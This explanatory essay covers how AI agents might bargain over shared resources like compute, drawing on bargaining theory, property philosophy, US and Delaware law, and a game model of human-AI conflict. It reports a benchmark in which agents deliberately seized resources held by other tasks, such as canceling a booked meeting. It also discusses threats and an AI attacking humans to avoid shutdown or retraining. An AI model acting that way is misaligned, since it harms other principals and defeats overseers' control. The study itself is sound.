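# Establishing recognized entitlements among AI agents before disputes arise

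## Why bargaining between AI agents depends on who holds what beforehand

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues goals over many steps and can use resources, make offers and carry out agreements. It acts on behalf of a person or organization, called its principal. Agents with different principals will often need the same scarce resource, such as computer time, money from a shared budget or access to a database, and may have to bargain for it. What each agent gets depends a good deal on what it would keep if the talks failed. If the agents already agree on who holds what, they only have to bargain over the gains from cooperation. If they don't, each has a reason to improve its position before the talks begin, which it can do by strengthening itself or by weakening the other side.

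Agents already bargain in this way in experiments. In *SCARCE*, Kumar, Abebe and colleagues (2026) gave five coding agents separate programming tasks, private deadlines and one shared machine, so they had to negotiate for turns on it. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) imagine a consumer version in which two personal assistants want the same holiday accommodation for the same date, and the one that gives way is paid. Compute, meaning processing power, differs from other things agents might bargain over because an agent needs it to run at all. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, points out that control over an agent's resources gives leverage over what the agent does.

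Few researchers have studied agreed holdings among AI agents directly. Most of the theory is about people, firms and states, and how far it applies to AI agents is partly a guess.

### The bargaining problem

Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, defines a bargaining situation as one in which the players have a common interest in cooperating but conflicting interests over how. For example, Aruna would sell her house for anything above £50,000, and Mohan would pay up to £70,000 for it. Any price in between leaves both better off, so they are dividing a surplus of £20,000. The feasible divisions are all the outcomes they could reach by agreeing. The disagreement point is what each gets if bargaining fails.

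Two sides may both prefer a deal to no deal, but this doesn't determine which deal they will make. *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020) describes the simplest game of this sort, in which two players each name a share of a pie and both get nothing if the shares add up to more than the whole. Splits of 50–50, 70–30 and 80–20 are all stable, meaning that neither player would gain by changing only their own demand, so the players need some further rule to settle on one.

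The best-known bargaining rule comes from Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), which sets out conditions that a reasonable solution should meet. Rasmusen restates them in plain language as four conditions. No other feasible outcome should make both parties better off. Swapping the parties' labels shouldn't change the solution, and neither should changing the units used to measure utility (a number for how much a party values an outcome). Removing divisions that the parties wouldn't have chosen anyway shouldn't change their choice. Only one rule meets all four conditions. Under this rule, if the parties would get a and b from a deal, and p and q without one, they choose the feasible outcome that maximizes the product of their gains, (a − p)(b − q).

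The proof starts by setting both disagreement payoffs to zero and choosing units so that the product of the payoffs is largest at (1, 1). The parties may agree on lotteries, so if a feasible outcome had payoffs that added up to more than 2, some mixture of it with (1, 1) would also be feasible and have a product above 1, which contradicts the choice of (1, 1) as the maximum. The feasible outcomes therefore fit inside a larger, symmetrical set whose edge is the line a + b = 2. In that set, (1, 1) is the only outcome that satisfies the conditions of efficiency and symmetry. Cutting the set back down to the feasible outcomes removes only options that were not chosen, so (1, 1) remains the solution.

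When two sides can transfer something between them and each values every extra unit the same, as people do with modest sums of money, the rule gives them equal gains. Suppose agents A and B, which have different principals, share a cluster of machines that supplies 100 GPU-hours a day. (One GPU-hour is an hour's work by one graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs AI models.) Each agent values every hour the same. Until they agree on a schedule, A can use 40 hours a day and B can use 20, and the other 40 sit idle. If A gets a hours under the agreement, the product of the gains is (a − 40)(80 − a), which is largest at a = 60. So A gets 60 hours and B gets 40, each 20 more than its fallback.

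Now suppose B acquires the means to disrupt A's jobs, so that in a standoff A would get only 10 hours of work done. (This ignores whatever B would lose by disrupting them.) The product becomes (a − 10)(80 − a), and the agents settle at 45 for A and 55 for B. B has gained 15 hours a day without disrupting any jobs. In general, A's share is (100 + A's fallback − B's fallback) / 2, so each hour that B can take off A's fallback shifts half an hour from A to B. B would benefit from devoting up to 15 hours' worth of resources a day to keeping that capacity, and A would benefit from devoting up to the same amount to preventing it, though none of those resources would get any work done.

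An outside option is something a party can do for itself without a deal, such as renting compute elsewhere. A threat is a conditional commitment to harm another party unless it concedes, where doing so would also harm the threatener. Threat capacity is the means an agent has acquired to impose such harm. Outside options and threats are hard to tell apart in the arithmetic above because both change what happens if there is no deal. They differ in whether a party would follow through. Muthoo stresses that a negotiator can ignore a threat that the other side would have no interest in carrying out when the time came. B would gain nothing by wrecking A's jobs after talks had collapsed, so the 45–55 settlement assumes that B has somehow bound itself to do it. Nash returned to the subject in 1953 with a model in which the parties choose their threats and commit to them.

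When checking a real system, it also matters whether an agent can use its fallback during the talks or only by ending them. Aruna goes on living in her house while she haggles, and the more she enjoys it, the less she minds delay. Muthoo calls this her inside option, and it raises the price she gets. A fixed offer from another buyer is different, because taking it would end the talks with Mohan. If the two would otherwise settle at £60,000, a rival offer of £59,000 changes nothing because Aruna wouldn't take it, while one of £65,000 forces Mohan to match it. So the 40 and 20 hours in the example have to be hours that the agents keep using while they disagree. If A could get 40 hours only by leaving the cluster for good, and neither agent could run anything in the meantime, they would split the cluster 50–50 and A's alternative would not affect the result.

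Esteban and Sákovics argue in *Endogenous bargaining power* that the Nash solution understates the value of power. In their example, two siblings inherit ten euros. If they fought over it, seven euros would go on costs such as lawyers' fees, the sibling with the better lawyer would get two, and the other would get one. The Nash solution splits the seven saved euros equally, giving them 5.5 and 4.5. But if the siblings agreed on the first three euros and then fought over the remaining seven, the same lawyers would divide those unequally too. Repeating this reasoning for each remainder gives 6.67 and 3.33. If a standoff over any remaining GPU-hours would likewise divide them in the same proportions as a standoff over the first hundred, A's share drops from about 67 to about 33 when B acquires its means of disruption, a loss of 33 hours compared with 15 under the Nash solution. Which figure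 is more accurate depends on whether the parties could keep fighting over each remaining part, as agents that share a machine every day probably could.

Whether AI agents bargain this way is less clear. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had language models negotiate the price of a house that was worth at least $225,000 to the seller and at most $235,000 to the buyer. In some runs, they told the models that one side had a strong or weak alternative and little or much time. With market information, GPT-4o-mini reached a median price of $225,000 in all six combinations, regardless of which side was supposed to be strong. The four models tested were small and are now well out of date, so this is poor evidence about current agents. Nash also assumed equal bargaining skill, but Tomašev and colleagues cite early evidence that more capable assistants get better deals for their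 users. It seems best to treat Nash's solution as a benchmark for what a fallback is worth to an agent that can make use of it.

### A fallback needs protection

The 60–40 settlement failed because B could change A's fallback. Nash's 1950 paper excludes that case by covering only situations in which neither party can affect the other's well-being without consent. Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 1*, looks at what happens without that assumption. If someone makes an unacceptable threat during a business negotiation, you might have the police arrest them, whereas after an ordinary failed negotiation you would go home. The other person's fallback therefore depends on how they behaved in the talks, so a theory can no longer take it as a fixed number from the start. Critch argues that a constant walk-away price is meaningful only if both parties have a safe and stable place to walk away to.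 For people that place is often their home, and norms against attacking others or meddling in their private affairs make bargaining simpler everywhere else because they protect that option.

A party's fallback therefore depends on what protections already exist. Critch suggests looking first for a physical boundary, strong enough that each party can withdraw behind it and use what is inside. For A, this might be a separate machine that B cannot reach. If there is no such boundary, a social convention may protect one. For example, B could interfere with A's jobs, but agents on this cluster don't do that. If there is no convention either, one can ask whether the parties would have agreed to respect each other's boundaries from behind a veil of ignorance, before knowing which party each would be. If so, Critch suggests, they might count as having already agreed, without ever having communicated.

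These protections differ greatly in strength. A physical boundary works even against an agent that recognizes no entitlements. A convention works as long as agents expect it to. An agreement that B would have made gives B a reason to leave A's 40 hours alone, but it doesn't stop B from taking them, and two agents may well disagree about what they would have agreed to. Critch labels this part of the essay as research ideas and offers no formal model of it. Shared compute poses a further difficulty because, unlike a home or a living cell, it has no edge that anyone can find, so 40 of the cluster's 100 hours have no boundary until somebody defines one.

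Commenting on Critch's post, Vladimir Nesov raised another problem: the parties can bargain over the fallbacks themselves. If a deal would cross someone's boundary, the parties move a step from trade towards conflict. They may then bargain again from tighter, less comfortable boundaries, with a further step towards conflict below that. For example, B might offer to leave A's jobs alone for a fee, and that negotiation would have its own disagreement point.

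### What makes an entitlement recognized

Nash's worked example assumes that Bill and Jack agree on who owns what, but doesn't explain why they agree. Bill has a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack has a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. In the solution, Bill gives Jack everything except the box and receives everything except the hat. The pen is worth ten to Bill and only one to Jack, and Jack can get something in return for it because both of them treat it as Jack's.

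An entitlement is a holding or permitted use that an agent may keep without the other party's consent. It is recognized only when the parties accept it, know that the others accept it, and use it as the starting point for bargaining. If B accepts A's 40 hours but A doesn't know that, A will keep devoting resources to defense. For an AI agent, "accept" and "know" can simply refer to how it plans and what it expects other agents to do. Together, recognized entitlements form a baseline from which the parties measure gains, losses and concessions. With 40 and 20 as the baseline, A and B settle at 60 and 40 even if B could disrupt A's jobs.

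Mere possession falls well short of this, because an agent can know who has something without accepting that they may keep it. In *ClashBench*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) started a task that occupied a resource, such as a GPU, a network port or a meeting room, and then gave an agent a second task that needed the same resource. Across 17 models, the agent completed its own task at the expense of the first in 44.5% of runs. One agent, asked to book a room for a client meeting, canceled a recurring team meeting that had the only suitable room. Agents explicitly noted the conflict in about 65% of runs, and in more than two thirds of those they deliberately interfered anyway.

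Agents displaced the first task about as often when it held its resource under an explicit lock or lease, the software counterpart of a title (54.5% of runs), as when it used shared files and settings that any task could overwrite without an error (54.3%). Xie and colleagues describe the benchmark as a stress test. They built every case around a conflict and gave the agents enough privileges to win it, so these figures don't measure how often such things happen in practice. The results do show that a claim can be formally in order and still have no effect on the other party. A legal right can fail in the same way. A's principal may have a contract for 40 hours a day, but if B ignores it, and A expects B to ignore it, the agents will not start bargaining from 40, whatever a court might later award.

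A claim that only one side asserts is weaker still. In Kumar and colleagues' experiment, one agent dismissed an appeal to order of arrival in the queue, saying it had "never been established as a tiebreaker" in any earlier round. Another rule, ranking by ascending task number, gained more acceptance. One agent proposed it as a neutral rule that every agent could apply without coordination. Another later cited it as the established tie-break, ranked itself third on that basis, and noted that most of the ballots already cast agreed. This rule governed turns, not holdings, but it had the marks of recognition because the agents followed it, could see others following it, and reasoned from it. Agents made rules of this kind fairly rarely, in 19% of negotiating rounds when they ran on Claude Opus 5 and in 7% or fewer with each of the other seven models.

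### The decisions to be made

Anyone who wants A and B to start from 40 and 20 hours has to justify those numbers. A may have 40 hours today only because it grabbed them last week, so they need a test of whether a holding is legitimate. They also have to choose whether to base the allocation on human law, the decisions of the principals or the cluster's operator, or the agents' own habits, because these may lead to different allocations.

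The baseline should exclude threats. B's ability to rent machines elsewhere and its ability to wreck A's jobs both change what happens without a deal, but only the first should count. If B learns that next month's usage will become the permanent baseline, it has a strong reason to seize what it can this month. A baseline that both agents accept while they are evenly matched must also stay in force after one becomes much stronger.

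## Choosing a test for when a holding is legitimate

Suppose agent A has sole use of a storage cluster, and agent B wants some of it. A may have arrived first and filled the empty disks. The cluster's operator may have assigned A the space. Or the two agents may have shared the cluster evenly until A threatened to disrupt B's jobs and B left. A record of who is using the disks today would look the same in each case.

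Whether A's holding is justified is a separate question from whether B will accept it. B might accept a holding that A got by bullying because B has no better option, or ignore a fair one because B is strong enough to. Writers on property often try to answer both questions with a single argument.

### Tracing a holding back to its origin

John Locke argued in *Two Treatises of Government* (1690) that the legitimacy of a holding depends on how the holder got it. As Hubin and Lambeth (1988) explain in *Providing for Rights*, the argument starts from people's exclusive right to their own bodies, and so to their labor. By mixing their labor with something unowned, they gain a right to that too, as long as they leave enough, and as good, for others. Robert Nozick adapted this in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He read Locke's condition, now called the Lockean proviso, as meant to ensure that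 nobody ends up worse off because they can no longer use the thing. On Nozick's theory, a holding is just if its owner acquired it in this way or received it by voluntary transfer from someone entitled to it. Anyone who took it by force or fraud owes the victim redress.

The step from labor to ownership is weak. Nozick himself asked why you should gain a thing by mixing your labor with it, rather than lose the labor. Torek (1994), in *Liberties, Not Rights*, notes that a crop depends on fertile land and sunlight as well as on the farmer, so the farmer's work doesn't explain why others must stay off the land. Similarly, A's work in compiling a dataset may give it (or its principal) a claim to the dataset, but hardly a claim to the disks that store it.

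The disks also have an owner already. On this theory, arriving first gives A a claim only if the owner left the space open to anyone and B can store its data equally well elsewhere. The operator's assignment gives A a good claim if the operator owns the cluster or acts for whoever does. If A drove B out, A has no claim and owes B either the 50 terabytes or compensation.

A test based on a holding's history works only if that history is free of wrongful takings. Lindsay (2021), in *A Defense of Humean Property Theory*, notes that most land titles, traced back far enough, begin with someone taking the land by force or fraud. A seller without good title usually can't pass one on, so a single old theft can undermine every later sale. This is probably less of a problem for compute, because hardware is only a few years old and its purchase and assignment usually leave records. Lindsay makes a similar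 exception for patents and copyrights, which are mostly recent.

### Relying on settled practice

David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that property rests on convention, a pattern of behavior that each party follows because it expects the others to, though another pattern would also have worked. Such patterns can develop by trial and error, without an authority.

Lindsay defends this view by arguing that people waste effort on fighting and guarding when nobody respects anyone's possessions. Many different rules would end the waste, but only if people treat the rule they have as settled. Those who disagree about fairness can still agree that the existing rule is better than having none, whereas reopening everyone's holdings to fit a better theory of justice risks bringing the fighting back. So a convention can turn possessions into property even if people first got them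 through "luck, thuggery, and fraud".

In the storage cluster, whether coercion undermines A's claim therefore depends on when A made its threat. If the agents already respected each other's files by then, A broke the convention and has no claim under it. If the convention formed later and left each agent with whatever it had, A became entitled to its 100 terabytes.

Jeremy Waldron objected that a process like this produces only a balance of power, which doesn't make anyone's share rightful. Lindsay replies that once people rely on a convention and benefit from it, anyone who breaks it takes the benefits and leaves the burdens to others, which is unfair in the way cheating is. This seems right, but it applies only to those who benefit, and Lindsay accepts that some distributions give the have-nots very little reason to comply. B has a reason to leave A's disks alone only if the same convention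 also protects something of B's, such as its compute and budget.

### Asking an authority

Thomas Hobbes denied that property could exist without a government. In *Leviathan* (1651), he held that where there is no common power, a thing is yours only for as long as you can keep it. On this view, A gains no entitlement by coming first or by driving B out, though driving B out does B no injustice if no authority is in place. An operator's assignment creates an entitlement if both agents are subject to the operator's power.

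Immanuel Kant took a position between Locke and Hobbes in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797). If I claim a thing as mine, I put everyone else under a duty to leave it alone, and Kant argued that only a common will backed by public law can impose such a duty, not one person's will. Before public law exists, possession is provisionally rightful. The possessor may defend it, but must be willing to join the others under an authority that can settle disputes over it. So A has a provisional claim if it simply arrived early, but if it drove B out, it violated B's provisional claim to 50 terabytes.

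Hobbes and Kant were writing about states, and an operator is a poor substitute for one if it takes sides. If the operator is also A's principal, its assignment is just one party's will imposed on the other, and Kant thought that could not bind anyone. Lindsay's more practical worry is that when an authority can redefine property as it likes, people start fighting over who controls it. Agents might likewise put their efforts into influencing the operator.

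### Whether the baseline can include the results of coercion

The economist James Buchanan and the philosopher David Gauthier wanted to base the rules of social life on what self-interested people would agree to, but they disagreed about where the bargaining should start.

In *Constitutional Contract*, a chapter of *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), Buchanan imagines two people on an island without law. Each divides their effort between producing food, guarding it and stealing the other's. Eventually neither can gain by changing that division. Buchanan calls their holdings at that point the natural distribution, a term he took from Winston Bush. Both would be better off if they both stole and guarded less, so they can agree to disarm and then to recognize each other's property.

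Buchanan gives no special status to a rule that people keep what they produce. Before any agreement, the natural distribution is the only position that stands out, and some people may do better in it than by living off their own work. A good thief with poor land won't accept a rule that everyone keeps what they grow unless the others hand over some goods first. If the parties are unequal enough, the weak may agree to work for the strong in return for slightly more than bare subsistence, which Buchanan calls a slave contract. He wants to know which rights would emerge among people who start out unequal, and he isn't recommending such a contract.

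The next chapter, *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, follows such an agreement over time. Suppose a conflict would leave A with 10 units and B with 2, and disarming gives each of them 5 more, so they settle at 15 and 7. Later, A comes to think a conflict would leave them with 6 each. B's 7 units are then barely more than it could get by fighting, so A may agree to move to 13 and 9 for security. An equal split of the gains, measured from the new fallback, would give them 11 each. In a large group, A can hold out as long as it trusts the enforcer to protect its 15. Buchanan expects trouble when holdings drift far from what people think they could get by renegotiating, regardless of how they got those holdings. He treats existing rights as if they were legitimate because any change has to start from them, though he denies that this amounts to defending them.

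Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) rejected both this starting point and John Harsanyi's, in which each side carries out its most effective threat. The two differ because the natural distribution includes only aggression that leaves the aggressor better off, whereas carrying out a threat may also hurt the side that made it. Gauthier's version of the Lockean proviso forbids bettering your own situation through interaction that worsens someone else's. Lehning's *Right Constraints* stresses that the parties bargain from the resulting rights rather than over them, because a fair procedure gives an impartial result only if it starts from an impartial position.

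According to Torek, Gauthier argues that self-interested parties would insist on this partly because the threat behind a coerced bargain is unreal. People pay a former raider because they fear a return to raiding, but a return would benefit nobody. This is true if both sides would do worse in a conflict than by living off what they produce, in which case the raider is bluffing. But Buchanan's skilled thief does better by stealing, and would have reason to start again when the payments stopped.

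Gauthier's argument from incentives is stronger. If the baseline for bargaining includes coerced gains, everyone has a reason to coerce others before bargaining begins. *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice* (Koons 1994) illustrates this with a game in which two players who leave each other alone get 3 each. If the baseline includes gains from predation, a lone predator gets 4 and its victim gets 1, so both players prey on each other and end up with 2 each. If the baseline excludes those gains, any predation leaves both players with 2, so neither has a reason to try it.

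However, Koons shows that this doesn't establish the proviso. The parties could instead use a hypothetical conflict in which they fight with their natural abilities but without anything they had invested in attack or defense. Arming would then be pointless, though a naturally strong party would still get more. This seems hard to apply to AI agents, because their abilities all come from somebody's investment.

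Gauthier also thinks that rational agents would have a policy of refusing unfair bargains, since an agent willing to accept anything invites others to demand most of the gains. Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman object that an agent that refuses loses a deal, while everyone shares the deterrent effect, so each does better by accepting and letting others refuse. Koons repairs the argument by having agents also shun anyone who accepts unfair bargains. Once nearly everyone does this, nobody gains by stopping. The repair works only if agents can read each other's policies fairly well, and it would work for any standard of fairness they shared. Which standard they adopt is a coordination problem, and Koons expects a society to keep the one it already has, so Gauthier's argument ends up depending on convention. Free riding may be less of a problem among AI agents, because one developer can give the same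 policy to many of them at once.

### Applying the proviso to a shared resource

Oddly, A can drive B out of the storage cluster without violating the proviso. Gauthier judges whether you have bettered your situation by comparing it with what you would have had in the other party's absence. Without B, A would have had all 100 terabytes, so A doesn't better itself by driving B out. B is much worse off, but that alone doesn't violate the proviso. Hubin and Lambeth report that Gauthier accepts the same conclusion about someone whose waste kills the fish of a neighbor downstream, because the polluter is no better off than if the neighbor weren't there. A would violate the proviso if it kept B's datasets for its own use.

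*24. Morals by Agreement* (2009), a blog post on the book, quotes a broader wording, under which nobody should enter a bargain worse off than they would be with no interaction. That rules out the eviction, but no division of the cluster can satisfy it, since each agent would have all 100 terabytes if the other didn't exist. One could instead measure A's gain starting from the 50 terabytes it had before it made the threat. This gives the verdict Gauthier presumably wants, but it assumes the earlier 50–50 division, which itself needs justifying. Viminitz (2016), in *Getting the Baseline Right*, proposes comparing a deal with what would happen if the parties failed to agree, not with what would have happened if they had never met. For B, that depends on whether A would carry out its threat, which leads back to Buchanan.

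Gauthier tries to justify exclusive ownership with the example of Eve, who claims part of an island that several families use in common. With secure tenure, she can farm it so intensively that she needs less land than before, which leaves the others better off too. Torek answers that an intruder who compensates Eve for her work and her plans hasn't worsened her situation, so the proviso gives her no right to keep people out. Someone who would have farmed the plot in her absence may even take some of the crop without compensating her, since this only restores what they would have had. By the same reasoning, B could take some of the disks from A if A merely came first.

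### Where the tests disagree

| Test | A came first | The operator assigned the space | A pressured B to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition and transfer (Locke, Nozick) | Only if the space was open to all and B has an equally good alternative | Yes, if the operator had good title | No, and A owes B redress |
| Settled practice (Hume, Lindsay) | Yes, if agents there respect first use | Yes, if agents there respect assignments | No if a convention already protected B; yes if one later formed around A's holding and B benefits from it |
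| Public authority (Hobbes) | No | Yes, if both agents are subject to the operator | No, unless an authority confirms it |
| Public authority (Kant) | Provisionally | Yes, if the operator can speak for both sides | No |
| Natural distribution (Buchanan) | Only what A could hold in a conflict | Yes as a starting point, but open to renegotiation if power shifts | Yes, as far as A could hold it in a conflict |
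| Proviso (Gauthier) | Yes if B is no worse off than under sharing, though Torek denies this | Yes, if A did not get it at B's expense | No in intention, but the strict wording allows it |

Under every test, the operator's assignment is legitimate if some condition is met, and several of these conditions are fairly easy to check, such as whether the operator owns the cluster. Someone setting up holdings can therefore often avoid choosing between the tests by getting an assignment from a neutral operator that both agents answer to. If A got the space by pressure, they have to choose. Anyone who wants to discourage threats has a reason to prefer a test under which A's claim fails however long A has held the space.

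### Why a justified holding may still fail

B may go along with any of these outcomes without thinking it fair. *24. Morals by Agreement* quotes Gauthier, who imagines someone seizing the products of his labor and then offering him a deal: "I may be compelled to accept, but I will not voluntarily comply." If A drove B out and now offers it 20 terabytes, B gains by taking them, but B also has a reason to reopen the matter as soon as it is stronger. So B's current cooperation is poor evidence that A's holding is justified or secure.

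Gauthier concedes that the proviso holds only between rough equals, because a party with far better technology may do better by coercing the other than by cooperating. A much more capable agent might therefore reject even a baseline that every theory of justice approved.

Buchanan's natural distribution is more useful for helping predict which holdings someone will challenge than for justifying them. Suppose a fair ruling gives A and B 50 terabytes each, but A could end up with the equivalent of 80 through conflict, after subtracting the resources it would use up. A won't accept 50 out of self-interest alone. The operator could make up the difference, as in Buchanan's transfer, but this would give every other agent a reason to acquire the same power. The operator could instead restrict A's access so that A could no longer get 80 through conflict.

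## Property assigned by human law and by an agent's principal

Human law can give AI agents entitlements in two ways. An agent can use what its principal owns, in which case a dispute between agents is legally a dispute between their principals. Or the law can let the agent, or a company that the agent runs, hold property itself. Agents today mostly use their principals' property, and several US states have passed laws to keep it that way.

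### Using what the principal owns

Under current US law, an AI system has no rights or duties and belongs to whoever made it, as Salib and Goldstein (2026) explain in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. The owner may copy, restrict, retrain or delete it, and may keep whatever it earns. So if agent A has 40 GPU-hours a day on a shared cluster, its principal has rented those hours and lets A use them. If agent B disrupts A's jobs, A's principal may be able to sue B's principal, but A can't sue anyone.

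This arrangement needs no new law, and a court can identify someone and order them to pay. But A's claim to the hours is weaker than its principal's, because the principal can reassign them at any time. If A offers B ten of next month's hours, B needs to know whether A has the authority to give them away. The prospect of a lawsuit between principals also deters B only if B considers its principal's losses when it plans.

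A principal may also hold a right but be unable to let an agent exercise it. Someone with an account on a shopping site can search and buy there by hand, but the site might block software that does this for them. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, ask who should decide whether such software is allowed. They define a delegation right as an account holder's authority to have an automated proxy exercise their existing privileges. The account holder can revoke this authority, and the proxy acts in the account holder's name and can do only what the account holder could.

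Their model has three parties: a user, the company that provides the agent, and the platform. Each first makes investments that are worth little outside the relationship, such as the user's work in setting up routines for the agent. The parties then divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds when they join one at a time, taken over every possible order.

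A platform's power to block agents affects how the gains from automated use are divided. Suppose automated use is worth 12 a month if the user, the agent provider and the platform all cooperate, and nothing unless both the user and the provider take part. If the platform can block the agent, the user and provider have a joint disagreement point of zero, meaning they get nothing without the platform's cooperation, and each of the three parties receives 4. If the user has a protected right to delegate, that disagreement point might be 9, because the user and provider could proceed without the platform's help. They would then receive 5.5 each, and the platform would receive 1.

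The veto also discourages investment. Suppose the user could spend 1.3 on better routines that would add 3 to the value of automated use, with or without the platform's help. The user's share would rise by 1.5 with a protected right but by only 1 under the veto, so the investment is worth making only with the protected right.

An unconditional right would also cause problems, because agents can overload a platform or leak other people's data, and their providers don't bear all the harm. Zhang and Xu therefore propose certification. If an agent met checkable standards for authorization, auditing, request limits and data use, a platform could not refuse it merely for being automated. The platform could still block any other agent. In their simulations, this compromise does best under the parameter values they chose, which they don't present as estimates of any real dispute. They also expect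 the best rule to vary, with more control for the platform where privacy and security matter most.

Whether the platform's veto counts as a threat depends on who is entitled to decide how people use their accounts. If the platform is, blocking an agent is a refusal to trade, but if the user is, blocking the agent takes away something that belongs to the user. A delegation right wouldn't settle disputes between two users' agents. If both want the last room in a hotel, each may use its principal's account to book it, and neither has a claim against the other.

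### Laws against AI ownership

Legislators in twelve US states have introduced bills since 2022 that deny AI systems legal personhood, declare them non-conscious or include related provisions, according to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a summary of a report on these bills. Four have passed. Idaho passed its law in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), and Tennessee has since passed one. Utah's law bars courts and government bodies from recognizing AI systems, land, plants or bodies of water as legal persons, according to Fox News. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a bill 94 to 2 in March 2026.

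Some of the pending bills mention property. House Bill 469 would bar an AI system from owning, controlling or holding title to any property, according to the Ohio Legislature's analysis. It would also bar the system from managing a company. The bill would attribute the system's assets to the person responsible for its "development, deployment, or operation". Three different companies could fill those roles, so the bill could create the kind of ownership dispute it appears to rule out.

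### Delaware's proposed AI company

Delaware is considering the opposite approach. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, July 2026) describes an "artificial intelligence company", or AIC, which an AI agent would run day to day. The company could own and sell property, take on obligations, and sue or be sued in its own name. *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) points out that the two people who wrote the plan would also carry it out. Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, would run the program, and Nay founded and heads Norm Ai, the firm leading the partnership that is developing the framework.

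No AIC exists yet. The text is a draft bill dated June 2, 2026. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reported that on October 26 the chairman of the US House Oversight Committee asked Delaware's governor for documents about it. On November 19, Quinn's *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026) reported that nobody had yet introduced the bill in the state legislature.

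Under the Delaware General Assembly's draft *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), the AIC would own the property, rather than the agent. A single member would own the AIC and have the right to its profits. During the trial program, that member would have to be a Delaware entity, such as a corporation. The member wouldn't be liable for the AIC's debts unless it failed to fund the company properly or used it for fraud or a willful violation of law. The AIC's assets would have to exceed its liabilities by a minimum amount that the Secretary of State sets, and it would have to keep at least that much in cash or close equivalents. So if B were an AIC and wrecked A's jobs, A's principal could sue B and collect from its assets.

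These holdings would be temporary, since each test could last at most 24 months and the whole program at most 30 months. The Secretary of State could immediately suspend a participant and order its AIC dissolved, given reasonable grounds to believe that the participant was breaking the law or acting against public policy. The only appeal would be to a committee that the Secretary chairs. Because anyone dealing with an AIC could file a complaint, a rival might gain leverage over it by threatening to file one. Under the draft, the records that participants submit would also be exempt from public disclosure, so another agent couldn't use them to check whether an AIC had the required funds.

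### Salib and Goldstein's case for AI property rights

Salib and Goldstein would go further and let AI systems themselves make contracts, own property and sue for damages. They argue that these rights would make people safer, because an AI with something to lose from conflict has a reason to keep the peace. Their argument doesn't depend on AI systems being conscious or having moral worth.

Their model has two players, "humans" and "AIs". The AIs have goals that people don't share, can plan strategically, and have some chance of winning a conflict but aren't certain to. Each player can attack or ignore the other. An attack by humans means shutting the AIs down, retraining them or taking total control of them, and an attack by AIs means anything that stops people from pursuing their own goals. Each player would try to disable the other permanently, since a more limited attack invites retaliation.

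| | AIs attack | AIs ignore |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| Humans ignore | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If the AIs hold back, humans get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back too. If the AIs attack, humans get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. The AIs face the same choice, so each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both attack and get 2,000 between them instead of 6,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side's best move leads to a result that is worse for both. It assumes that attacking is better than having to defend, and Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other payoffs would give a different game. Threatening the AIs with punishment wouldn't help, because they already expect people to shut them down.

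A bare right not to be deleted does little better. In this version, humans can exploit the AIs within limits, and the AIs can obey or attack. If the AIs obey, they get 1,500 and humans get 3,500. This is stable because the AIs would get only 1,000 by attacking and humans would get only 3,000 by leaving them alone. But if a lone attacker in the original game got 3,999 instead of 5,000, there would be only 3,999 to divide when humans exploit and AIs obey, and no division could give the AIs more than 1,000 and humans more than 3,000. Humans also lose something whenever they honor the right, so the AIs have reason to doubt that humans will honor it.

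Trade is different because both sides gain from it. In a single exchange without enforceable contracts, a buyer and a seller get 3 each if both perform and 1 each if neither does. If only one performs, the cheat gets 5 and the other gets nothing, so neither performs. Once a court can award damages, each side ends up with 2 if one cheats while the other performs, so both do better by performing.

Humans and AIs couldn't rely on a contract not to attack each other, because the winner of a conflict could destroy the courts meant to enforce it. They could still make small contracts, such as giving an AI computing time in return for a vaccine. But the AI would need property rights, or someone could confiscate the computing time as soon as the AI received it. It would also need the right to sue for damage, because if people could destroy it freely, their offers would be closer to threats than to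 bargains.

In each round of the combined game, the players can trade for 3 each, or one can attack and end the game with the payoffs in the table. After 1,667 rounds, each side has gained 5,001 from trade, which is more than a successful attack yields. The number of rounds has to be open-ended because if both players knew which round was the last, each would expect an attack then, so each would have a reason to attack a round earlier, and so on back to the start.

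This result has two weaknesses. Attacking remains stable even after the AIs have rights, because a player that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. Rights make peace possible, but each side still has to expect the other to choose it. The model also fixes an attacker's total at 5,000 no matter how late it attacks, whereas a real attacker might seize the wealth that trade had built up.

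The result also depends on how patient the players are. Salib and Goldstein don't model discounting, where players value later payoffs less, and suggest that including it would generally just require more rounds. But if a payoff keeps a fraction δ of its value for each round of delay, endless trade is worth 3 / (1 − δ), which is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. With one trade a day, a player that discounts the future by more than about 20% a year would prefer a successful attack to any amount of trade. The payoffs are only illustrative, but the result depends on how large each trade is compared with what an attacker could seize.

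Some evidence from human societies suggests that trade reduces conflict. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding less religious violence today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a history of trading. In a randomized trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. Trade can only have this effect while each side has something the other wants. If power shifts toward much more capable AIs, people might no longer have anything to offer them.

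### What the model leaves open about two AIs

Salib and Goldstein's model treats all AIs as a single player. They defend this by suggesting that the first AI with human-level abilities may be the only important one for a while, and that its copies may share its goals. They also note that AIs aligned with rival groups of people would conflict with each other, but they don't model that case.

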